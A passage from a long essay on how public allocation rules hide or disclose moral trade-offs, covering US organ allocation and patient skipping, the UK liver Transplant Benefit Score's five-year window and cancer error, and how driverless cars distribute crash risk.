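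The early results were mostly good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that national and multicenter studies found more candidates received transplants and fewer died waiting. Women's adjusted transplant rate rose from 68% to 84% of men's, according to HealthDay's *Women Continue to Be Less Likely to Receive Lung Transplants Than Men* (2025). But patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors, unexpectedly received fewer transplants, and OPTN raised their points within seven months.

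### Skipping patients on the list

A published ranking doesn't help a patient if the people who offer the organs don't follow it. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines out-of-sequence allocation as offering or giving an organ to someone in a way that departs from the ranking and breaks OPTN policy. For kidneys, the practice grew quickly:

| Period | Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | Share of deceased-donor kidney transplants |
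|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 1,544 (about 309 a year) | |
| 2020 | 342 | 2% |
| 2023 | 2,927 | 16% |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 22.6% |

These figures come from three studies, which may have used slightly different counting methods. In the earliest, *Deceased donor kidneys allocated out of sequence by organ procurement organizations*, three of 58 organizations accounted for 64 percent of the exceptions. The figures for 2020 and 2023 are from Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Health Equity*, a law firm's summary of a study that also found socioeconomic disparities in who received these kidneys. HCPLive (2026) reports the 2024 figure.

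The usual defense of skipping patients on the list is that it saves organs. A kidney deteriorates while hospitals consider and decline it, so the staff of a procurement organization may go straight to a hospital that is likely to accept it. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado Anschutz, says that they are "just trying to find a home for it". This argument is serious because following the list helps nobody if the kidney is discarded.

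But the timing suggests that this explains only some of the skipping. According to HCPLive, the median point at which organizations left the list fell from candidate 393 to candidate 28. Unlike a kidney that doctors have declined for hundreds of candidates, one they have declined for 27 may not need rescuing. OPTN also reports that the share of organs going unused rose along with skipping. This doesn't prove that skipping failed to reduce waste, because organizations may also have been recovering more organs that were hard to place, and even more might have gone unused without skipping.

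Hospitals can also skip their own patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *"List Diving" Skips Top Candidates Awaiting Donor Kidneys* describes centers that routinely pass over their highest-ranked candidate for a lower one, with little oversight. In both cases, staff in effect apply a second rule, case by case, alongside the one the public debated. A patient can study the public rule, calculate her score and never learn that someone skipped her. HRSA estimated that skipping had affected about 90 percent of patients on the waiting list, according to OPTN (2025).

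A patient would need case-level disclosure to learn that she was skipped and why. For example, a notice could tell her that she ranked twelfth for a kidney that went to the fortieth candidate, and give the reason. Procurement organizations already enter a code for each skipped patient, but one of the codes is "Other". *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* argues that irregular coding hides some out-of-sequence allocations. OPTN plans to require a documented justification whenever staff use "Other".

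The government has responded mainly by being more open. In August 2025 it launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence allocation. HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* describes the dashboard as a way for patients and researchers to help spot patterns. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, organizations had skipped patients for 19 percent of deceased-donor transplants in 2024, and the dashboard showed 15.2 percent for June 2025. By November, skipping for lungs was close to its level before the 2023 score. Scrutiny seems to have worked quickly, though some OPTN board members doubted that the improvement would last once people stopped watching.

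Progress on the dashboard has since been slow. In June 2026 the public still couldn't see the figures by organ, according to OPTN (2026). GAO found in January that the government had no detailed plans for fixing the weaknesses its contractors had identified across the system.

### Changing the lung score to stop the skipping

Skipping eventually led to a change in the public rule as well. In October 2025 HRSA reported that skipping in lung allocation had increased after the 2023 score took effect. The score puts candidates from many distant hospitals near the top of the list, and contacting them takes time. One member of the lung committee calculated that working through the first 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours, allowing an hour for the first replies and half an hour for each candidate after that.

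OPTN's board asked the committee for a change that would simplify the list. Twelve committee members voted to leave the score unchanged for now. Skipping was already falling, and simulations suggested that giving more weight to short distances could slightly reduce transplants for children and short candidates, who are more often women. Nine members said that if the board insisted on a change, they would choose a version that raised the weight on distance to 15 percent, and three abstained. On November 20 the board adopted that version as an emergency measure, 30 to 2, according to OPTN (2025).

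The new weights took effect on May 7, 2026, and reverse the result for G and H:

| Component | New maximum | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 23.61 | 5.80 | 0.89 |
| Survival after transplant | 23.61 | 14.16 | 18.88 |
| Blood type | 4.72 | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Antibodies that rule out donors | 4.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Height | 4.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 18 | 18.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Past living donor | 4.72 | 0 | 0 |
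| Distance from the donor | 15 | 6.75 | 14.76 |
| **Total** | **100** | **31.43** | **34.82** |

Most of the public argument has been about the increase from 10 to 15 percent, but the board also adopted a new scale that takes away points much faster beyond 400 nautical miles. With the new weights and the old scale, G would still have won the lungs by about 1.2 points. People who want to know what a rule sacrifices need to see these scales as well as the weights, and ideally some worked cases.

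Because the weights were public, critics could make precise objections. In comments that OPTN published with the proposal, two doctors who run a lung program in Florida argued that older patients with scarred lungs, who already lose points for expected survival, would now lose access to distant donors too. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, wanted to restore the old weights. If distance had to keep its 15 percent, he proposed taking all 5 points from the 20 reserved for children, who he thought would keep an overwhelming advantage anyway. This is an explicit tragic trade-off between children and the adults who would otherwise lose points, and people discussed it calmly on a government website.

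The process was less open than the formula because the board invited public comment only after voting. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, joined a professional society and 17 other patient organizations in opposing the change. It reported nearly 350 comments sent through its website, but the site offered a template that took one minute, so the count is a poor measure of how widespread the anger was. A fault on OPTN's website also temporarily hid comments posted after May 22. The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

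The critics' complaint that the board took points from medical need and gave them to efficiency fits the experiments on taboo trade-offs. The board could answer that efficiency also saves lives, if a shorter list means fewer organs go to waste and fewer patients are skipped. But the decision was also unfair to patients like G, who lost priority though they had broken no rule, while the organizations that broke the old rule kept their discretion.

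### Scores for other organs

OPTN had planned similar composite scores for the other organs. In 2022 the registry that analyzes transplant data published simulations of four sets of weights for kidneys and pancreases (request described in SRTR, 2022). The work then stopped because more patients were being skipped on the waiting list, according to *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* (Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025 the board was still discussing whether to resume it, and the core of the 2014 kidney compromise remained in place.

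Researchers have tested a risk score for heart transplant candidates that would be harder to game than the current priority levels. In a study of 45,530 donor hearts, ranking by that score would have moved 67 percent of actual recipients down the list. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that the candidate ranked first would have had a 15.7 percent risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2 percent under the current rule. With this better measure of urgency, OPTN would still have to decide how much urgency should count.

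### Whether openness or scandal drives donors away

Donation does not appear to have suffered from public argument about allocation after 2014. Deceased donation kept growing after the fight over age and kidneys, the publication of the lung weights and the removal of the race adjustment. It fell in 2025 for the first time in over a decade, according to The Independent's *Less-than-perfect organs for transplant list recipients is Medicare’s latest proposal*. The earlier growth is only weak evidence that openness is harmless, because the number of donors also depends on how people die and how hard procurement organizations work, and it can rise even while people are leaving donor registries.

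The fall in 2025 followed news reports of patients who showed signs of life as surgical teams prepared to remove their organs. Although the teams stopped in time, thousands of people took their names off donor lists, according to HealthDay's *New Federal Plan Aims to Use More Donor Organs, Improve Transplant Safety* (2026). These people had reason to fear for their own lives, whatever they thought about how the network ranks patients. But The New York Times also reported on skipped patients, so some people may have withdrawn because they thought the system was unfair. Researchers could partly separate the two motives by comparing daily withdrawals from donor registries after each kind of story.

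Another change may soon affect donors' trust. Hospitals have kept donation teams away from families until the families decide to end life support, so that nobody suspects doctors of giving up on a patient for the sake of the organs. From November 18, 2026, the teams may talk to families who are still discussing that decision, NPR's *Are you an organ donor?* (2026) reports. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, says that relying on the old separation gave "a false sense of security" and that better coordination will prevent errors. Critics fear that families will feel pressure to end care and won't know which staff are there to save the patient.

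## Liver allocation in the United Kingdom

Even when a formula is public enough for outsiders to rebuild it, the people it ranks may have little idea whom it disadvantages. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, has used such a formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, to offer many donated livers to adults since March 2018. Before that, NHSBT offered livers to transplant centers by region, and each center chose a patient mainly by how ill the candidates were.

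### Counting five years of benefit

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) considered three goals: giving livers to the patients closest to death (need), to those who would live longest after a transplant (utility), or to those who would gain the most extra life from one (benefit). These goals would often favor different patients. NHSBT chose benefit, which combines the other two.

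The score uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results, and seven about the donor. They go into two statistical predictions, and the score is the difference between them:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both predictions stop after five years (1,826 days), so a patient who would live another 40 years after the operation gets no more credit than one who would die exactly five years after it.

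Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old both match the same liver.

| Years of life gained | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| After five years | 25 | 6 |
| Total | 26.5 | 8.5 |

The 65-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain three times as many years. To see how strong this preference is, let v be the value of a year after the cut-off as a share of the value of a year before it. The two patients tie when

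1.5 + 25v = 2.5 + 6v

which gives v ≈ 0.05. The younger patient would win if later years counted for even 6 percent as much as early ones, but the score counts them as nothing. This is a moral weight, like w in the invented hospital's formula. It is harder to notice because a weight of zero doesn't appear in any list of weights.

The developers chose the five-year window because five years of data were readily available and longer follow-up was not, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The window favors people who will die soon without a transplant. It avoids long-range forecasts, and it avoids ranking people by how many years they have left, which older Americans objected to in the early kidney proposals. But it does not count years of life gained after the fifth, so it gives no weight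 to the idea that someone who has lived only 30 years has a special claim to more.

Uncertainty about the distant future seems a weak reason to ignore it completely. In the example, the younger patient gains more in total as long as she gains more than seven years after the cut-off. Doctors could be confident that she would gain more than seven without knowing whether the true figure is 15 or 25.

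Real differences between age groups may be smaller, though. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who had transplants with people who did not, over a longer but still limited period. The average gain in survival was 4.93 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.43 at 30 to 49, 6.30 at 50 to 69 and 3.67 from 70 upwards. The youngest adults gained less than people in their fifties and sixties because they also survived longer without a transplant. Measuring benefit over a somewhat longer period would therefore not necessarily give young patients priority.

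### Younger patients' chances

Researchers in Edinburgh calculated the score for 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish transplant unit had assessed. The younger and older groups were equally ill by the standard British measure of severity, which is based on blood tests.

| Median prediction | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
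| Days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the prediction of survival without a transplant. About 83 percent of adults survive five years after a planned transplant, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*, so with the cut-off, one patient can do only slightly better than another. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its supporters had argued for adopting it mainly because it predicts survival after transplant.

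Three quarters of the younger patients scored below about 1,095, and three quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116. Some older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to be gravely ill to reach such a score. The researchers warn that the predictions may be inaccurate because of the short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data.

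Waiting times changed as these scores would suggest. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that the gap was 156 days by 2023. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that for patients under 45, "no matter how ill, it is impossible" to score high enough for priority. The Edinburgh figures suggest that this is only a small exaggeration.

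Younger patients wait longer partly because they survive longer, so a longer wait doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of dying. But waiting also causes harm that the score doesn't measure. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, a patient who had a transplant at 39 describes being too ill to work for much of a three-year wait. Others report suicidal thoughts. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told BBC News that younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely.

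### When cancer improved the forecast

The score also contained a clear mistake. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) created simulated patients with chronic liver disease and added liver cancer to their records. The added cancer reduced their chance of an offer, because the model predicted that it would help them survive without a transplant. A small tumor multiplied predicted survival by 2.08, and a large one by 1.49.

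Suppose a patient is expected to live 400 of the next 1,826 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, for a score of 1,200. If a small tumor raises the first figure to 832 and leaves the second unchanged, the score falls to 768.

In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were 58 percent more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or become too ill (relative risk 1.58, 95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

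The score used separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable on its own, so the problem could easily be missed in the printed numbers, but it became obvious when someone changed one fact about a patient and ran the score again. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes an alternative with a single model for both groups, which would make such a comparison more direct.

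Not every difference between the groups was an error. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues replied to the critics in the Lancet in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the reply was that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but not predicting that the same patient would live longer with cancer than without it.

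### What patients could find out

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned of the score by accident while on the waiting list. Narayanan and colleagues recount her story from the November 2023 Financial Times investigation. Her liver doctors knew little about the score, and the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. She found that doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal.

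She eventually found a web calculator built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the Lancet letter on cancer. She tried it and could see how much her age counted against her. Experts therefore had enough of the formula to reproduce it, and a patient could understand how it behaved once she had a usable tool.

NHSBT's own explanations were much less helpful. PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, a notice to patients at the launch, lists inputs such as age and blood tests. NHS Blood and Transplant's public web page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, says the scheme should increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. It does not mention the five-year window, so a reader would reasonably assume that "life-years" includes years after the fifth.

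### NHSBT's defense

Olive McGowan, NHSBT's chief nurse, told the BBC that the priority must be to prevent deaths on the waiting list. About 700 people were waiting for a liver at the time, and 69 people had died the previous year before getting one. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, added that any change in favor of one group would disadvantage another.

The Edinburgh researchers' findings partly support this defense. The researchers acknowledge that after the scheme began, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates became equal across age groups. Moving livers back to younger patients could reverse some of these changes. A 65-year-old who would live nine months without a transplant has a strong claim to a liver, even if a younger patient would gain more years over a lifetime.

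NHSBT's longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives the share of adult patients who died or became too ill for a transplant after joining the list for planned surgery:

| Time since joining the list | Range before the scheme | Range after it began |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

Some years were much better than before, but the worst was no better. The pandemic disrupted part of this period, and national sharing of livers started at the same time as the score. Either could have changed the number of deaths, so these figures can't show how many lives the score saved.

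They also don't show that the score needed to be so complicated. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, simulates ranking patients by survival on the waiting list, by survival after transplant, and by a score combining both. If the combined score mostly measures need in practice, NHSBT has to explain why it is better than a simpler score that measures need openly.

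The scheme covers only livers from donors who died from brain injury, about half of the total, and this limit gives younger patients some relief. Doctors at the nearest center decide who gets a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, calls this arrangement a lifeline for some of its patients. The arrangement is a good example of the discretion Mechanic defended, but it makes a patient's chances depend on which center is treating her.

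### Revisions up to 2026

NHSBT monitored the scheme from the start and changed it several times.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | The scheme began with models developed in 2014 |
| September 2019 | An accidental, untested change altered which patients the program put forward; NHSBT removed it after eight days |
| March–July 2020 | NHSBT suspended offers to named patients because of the pandemic |
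| October 2022 | NHSBT updated the numbers used in the score, partly to correct the problem for cancer patients |
| May 2023 | NHSBT stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in the hospital |
| By December 2025 | A formal review of the scheme finished, and work on carrying out its recommendations began |

The correction for cancer patients was slow even though insiders had noticed the problem. In 2020, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper for the advisory group that oversees liver allocation, recorded the monitoring committee's concern about how few offers cancer patients were getting. According to a 2021 NHS Blood and Transplant paper, the first attempt to update the score produced "unexpected results", so the group agreed to change the patients it used as a baseline. The new numbers arrived in October 2022, five months before the Lancet letter.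 In 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

None of these revisions removed the five-year window. The review went further, judging by PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the review's draft from September 2025. The draft recommended a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life, and a scheme that did not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support complained that some changes agreed earlier had still not happened after more than five years.

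In the winter of 2025–26, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe, who publicly criticised the scheme as a co-author of the Lancet letter, is now helping to replace it.

### Oversight, choice or concealment

The cancer error was an oversight. It served no value that anyone at NHSBT wanted to protect, and NHSBT corrected it, though too slowly.

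A patient group warned about the five-year window in 2015, which makes it harder to excuse as an oversight. The group said the cut-off would underestimate younger people's gains and that the proposed model did not account for how many more years a young person loses by dying. Narayanan and colleagues think the developers may not have realized how severe the effect was. But a 2024 paper by the developers discussed the five-year limit without mentioning that it lowers younger patients' priority.

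NHSBT could have defended the window as a way of putting urgent patients first. But it could not fairly say that each liver went to whoever would benefit most without also saying that it counted benefit only over five years. There is no good evidence that anyone meant to deceive patients. Still, silence and complexity kept the trade-off from the people it affected, which is concealment in the sense used here. NHSBT probably made a partly defensible choice and explained it so badly that it became concealment.

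Narayanan and colleagues argue that people who want to know whether an algorithm is fair should look first at what it predicts. Patients would have learned more from one sentence explaining that the score counts extra days of life over the next five years than from the list of 28 inputs, and more detail about those inputs would not have helped much. Before the launch, NHSBT could also have published typical scores by age and a few worked cases like the one above. Either would have made the age effect hard to miss. To answer the 2015 warning in writing, NHSBT would have had to say whether it accepted that effect, and why.

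A public calculator would have exposed both problems. Any doctor could have seen the score fall after adding cancer to a patient's record or changing the patient's age from 65 to 30. Meredith's doctor could have told her that her score was low because the model predicted she would survive much of the next five years without a transplant. PSC Support considers such a tool essential to any appeals process, because it is hard for patients to challenge scores they cannot see.

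## Driverless cars and the distribution of crash risk

NHSBT never stated the main trade-off in its liver score in a sentence patients could understand. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager stated the main trade-off for the company's future driverless cars in one such sentence, and the company disowned his statement within two weeks.

Christoph von Hugo, who was in charge of driver assistance and active safety, told the magazine Car and Driver at the Paris Motor Show that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". The magazine published this on October 7, according to Motor Authority. In Fortune, Morris (2016) took it to mean that the cars would save their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result.

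Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints a reply from Daimler, then Mercedes's parent company. Daimler said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo and that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. It added that deciding in favor of one person and against another is illegal in Germany, and that it aims to make all road users as safe as possible.

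Von Hugo had a reasonable argument that was overlooked in the dispute. A car can often predict what will happen to its passenger better than what will happen to a stranger. Suppose staying in lane has a 95 percent chance of saving the passenger, and swerving has a 60 percent chance of saving a pedestrian. Putting the passenger first then saves more lives on average. But if swerving had the same 60 percent chance of saving each of two pedestrians, it would save 1.2 lives on average, and the argument would fail. A pedestrian cannot tell from Daimler's statement what the car would do in either case, and no car can give everyone the highest possible safety when protecting one person endangers another.

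### Why a maker might stay silent

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. The table shows results from five of them. Answers not given as percentages are on a scale up to 100.

| Participants | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
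| 451 | Should a car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that protects you and a relative at all costs? | Median 50 |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy one that would sacrifice you both to minimize casualties? | Median 19 |
| 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average below 50 in every version |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a driverless car if the law doesn't require it to minimize casualties? | Median 59 |
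| 393 | How likely are you to buy one if the law does? | Median 21 |

In the remaining survey, people rated the casualty-minimizing car as highly for others to own as they did morally, but rated it lower as a car to buy for themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person does best if everyone else's car would sacrifice its passengers.

A carmaker loses something whichever rule it announces. Jalopnik points out that if the company promises to protect the occupants of an expensive car, it sounds monstrous to everyone else on the road, but if it promises to protect pedestrians, buyers learn that their own car might kill them.

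Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that a law requiring cars to minimize casualties could increase deaths by discouraging buyers. An invented example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year. If every car were driverless, 100 people would die each year under a rule that protects passengers and 95 under a rule that minimizes casualties. Assume that deaths fall in proportion to the share of driverless cars.

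| Policy | Share of driverless cars | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Openly protect passengers | 60% | 460 |
| Openly minimize casualties | 59% | 466 |
| Promise protection, secretly minimize casualties | 60% | 457 |

Losing one buyer in sixty is enough to cancel the benefit of the better rule, because crashes that force such a choice are much rarer than ordinary ones. Sidgwick's reasoning would again favor the secret policy, but that policy saves only three lives a year. If discovery cut the share of driverless cars to 50 percent, deaths would rise to about 548. The secret policy would therefore be worse than open protection if the chance of discovery exceeded about 3 percent.

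The surveys therefore give a carmaker little reason to lie but some reason to say nothing, since it can sell protective cars without announcing that they are protective. How well silence would work is unclear, because everyone in these surveys had read about the dilemma before saying what they would buy. What people said they would buy in 2015, when almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car, is also a poor guide to what they buy now.

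The Moral Machine, an online survey from MIT, lets visitors judge many crash scenarios and compare their answers with other people's. One of the preferences visitors tended to show was for sparing the young. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such public surveys, which may not reflect the real situation. The Moral Machine is particularly limited because its visitors know exactly who will die, whereas a real car has only rough probabilities and may have no data on anyone's age.

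### Speed, spacing and lane position

Some people think that driverless cars do not choose victims, so there is nothing to disclose. Von Hugo said that 99 percent of the engineering work goes into preventing situations in which a car would have to choose. If the engineers succeed, a published rule for choosing between victims would almost never apply.

A driverless car affects who is likely to get hurt long before any crash. IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, notes that when a car brakes and how much distance it keeps expose some people to more risk than others. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) also finds conflicts between legality, efficiency and comfort in routine driving.

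Suppose a driverless car is passing between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. If the car hits the cyclist, she suffers harm of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it hits the truck, the car's passenger suffers harm of 0.1. The truck driver is so well protected that we can leave him out. Risk is the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm, counted here per million passes.

| Position | Hits cyclist | Hits truck | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total |
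|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 12 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Middle | 8 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Near the truck | 7 | 35 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

A car passing between a cyclist and a truck will drive near the cyclist if it is designed to protect only its passenger, in the middle if it is designed to minimize total risk, and near the truck if it is designed to equalize risk. None of these cars decides to kill anyone, and a collision is very unlikely on any one pass. But in a billion passes, the car near the cyclist will hit 12,000 cyclists and the car in the middle will hit 8,000. The engineers who chose the lane position have distributed those injuries, whether or not they thought of it that way.

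### A planner with explicit weights

A group at the Technical University of Munich has written software that makes this choice openly. The planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* generates many possible paths for the next few moments, estimates each road user's risk on each path, and follows the path with the lowest cost. The part of the cost that concerns risk is

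risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility

Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. Worst harm is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The last term reduces the weight given to people responsible for creating a risk.

In the example, worst harm is the same in all three positions, because hitting the cyclist would be equally bad from any of them. Only slowing down would reduce it. If nobody has done anything wrong, the middle position costs 3w₁ + 2w₂ and the position near the truck costs 3.5w₁, leaving out worst harm. The two are equal when

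3w₁ + 2w₂ = 3.5w₁

or w₂ = 0.25w₁. The car moves towards the truck if equality gets more than a quarter of the weight given to average risk, and otherwise it stays in the middle.

The responsibility term discounts the risk to a person who has broken a traffic rule. Suppose the cyclist has broken one, and the planner ignores 60 percent of her risk when it calculates the average. The average risk is now (2.4 + 1) / 2 = 1.7 for the position near her and (1.6 + 2) / 2 = 1.8 for the middle, so if only the average counts, the car passes closer to her. Geisslinger and colleagues have a serious reason for including this term, since pedestrians who know that a car will always stop may start walking out in front of it. They never let the discount reach 100 percent, and they leave its size for each kind of violation to future research. That size seems at least as important to disclose as the weights,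 because it determines how much safety a person loses by breaking a traffic rule.

The planner also makes a taboo trade-off. In normal driving, it adds penalties for discomfort and delay to the penalty for risk. The car in the example could wait behind the cyclist, which would greatly reduce the risk to both people but make the passenger late. To limit this exchange of safety for time, Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk, so the car will stay behind a cyclist if overtaking is too dangerous. The car may exceed the limit only if no acceptable path is available, and the planner then ignores comfort and delay.

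The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others was significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. When they measured harm in the simulated accidents instead, much of the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists disappeared. They attribute this partly to errors in the risk estimates and partly to the small number of accidents. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the test did not cover the responsibility term.

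Geisslinger and colleagues have published their code but have not recommended any weights. They used equal weights in the simulations as an example, and want road users to agree on the real ones. They also mention letting each user choose. That would bring back the social dilemma, because most passengers would presumably choose the settings that protect them.

Publishing the weights would not settle whose estimate of the risk they apply to. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticize the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A driver cannot predict the movements of a car in her blind spot, so she is in more danger than an estimate based on that car's sensors would indicate. The researchers simulated 683 scenarios with a car that minimized its own risk, the risk to others or the average of the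 two.

Compared with the car that considered only its own risk, the car that used the average took on 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk, and the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The car that considered only others' risk did worst overall because it put itself in so much danger. These figures come from traffic that did not react to the car, and the researchers had to assign by hand how uncertain other drivers were about its movements. Still, the results show that a maker discloses little by saying that its cars "minimize risk", since all three of these cars did so. In its statement, Daimler mentioned a "risk-avoiding operating strategy" without saying whose risk the cars would avoid.

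### What public rules require

Governments have so far said more clearly what cars must not consider in a crash than how they should distribute risk. In 2017 a German ethics commission published what the transport minister called the world's first guidelines for automated driving. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, according to *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, TUM's interview with commission member Christoph Lütge. The interview's headline quotes the view that "programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

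The commission's guidelines prohibit a car in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, though they say general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. So a German car must not spare a child because she is young, although many visitors to the Moral Machine would want it to.

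The ban on personal features can make a car's predictions of harm less accurate, because an older pedestrian is more likely than a younger one to die from the same impact. A car that took age into account might save more lives. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age out of their harm estimates, partly to comply with such rules, and use the speed, mass and angle of the collision instead. Germany has in effect given up some accuracy so that cars do not rank people. A public body made this tragic trade-off openly, and it seems to have provoked nothing like the anger that von Hugo's remark did.

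The ban on offsetting victims is harder to apply to ordinary driving. Moving away from the truck to the middle of the lane reduces total risk from 7 to 6 but raises the cyclist's risk from 3.5 to 4. Calling this offsetting victims would be odd, because nobody is a victim yet and most cyclists will pass unharmed. But if it isn't offsetting, a carmaker can shift a lot of harm from some people to others without breaking the rule. Daimler's claim that the law forbids it to favor one person over another also leaves unclear whether shifting risk counts as favoring someone.

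According to a summary by Geisslinger and colleagues, a European Commission expert group's 2020 report treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. The group called for shared ethical principles and wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected to a similar level as other road users. People can check that last demand against a manufacturer's accident records even if nobody can read the company's software.

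Other official standards concern the total amount of risk. A United Nations framework prohibits automated vehicles from causing "any non-tolerable risk" but leaves open what people should tolerate. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark for safety. Such a benchmark can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another if regulators apply it only to the total. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists a year, while automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians and cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but people outside the cars would be in more danger. Regulators could expose such a transfer by requiring makers to report deaths and injuries separately for each group.

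### Juries and written calculations

A car company also has a legal reason to avoid writing down its trade-offs, because an injured person's lawyers may obtain the document. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, argues that American juries have punished car companies for analyzing risks at all.

His best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In 1972, another vehicle hit a Pinto from behind on a freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and seriously injuring Richard Grimshaw, a thirteen-year-old passenger. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The award was later cut to $3.5 million.

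Ford had calculated that a design change costing $11 per car would cost $137.5 million in total and bring safety benefits worth $49.6 million. It valued each death from burns at $200,000, roughly what courts awarded to families. The study concerned fires after rollovers, not rear impacts, and Ford wrote it in response to a proposed regulation. But the press attacked Ford for it, and Viscusi says that the plaintiffs used it in court to show Ford's disregard for life.

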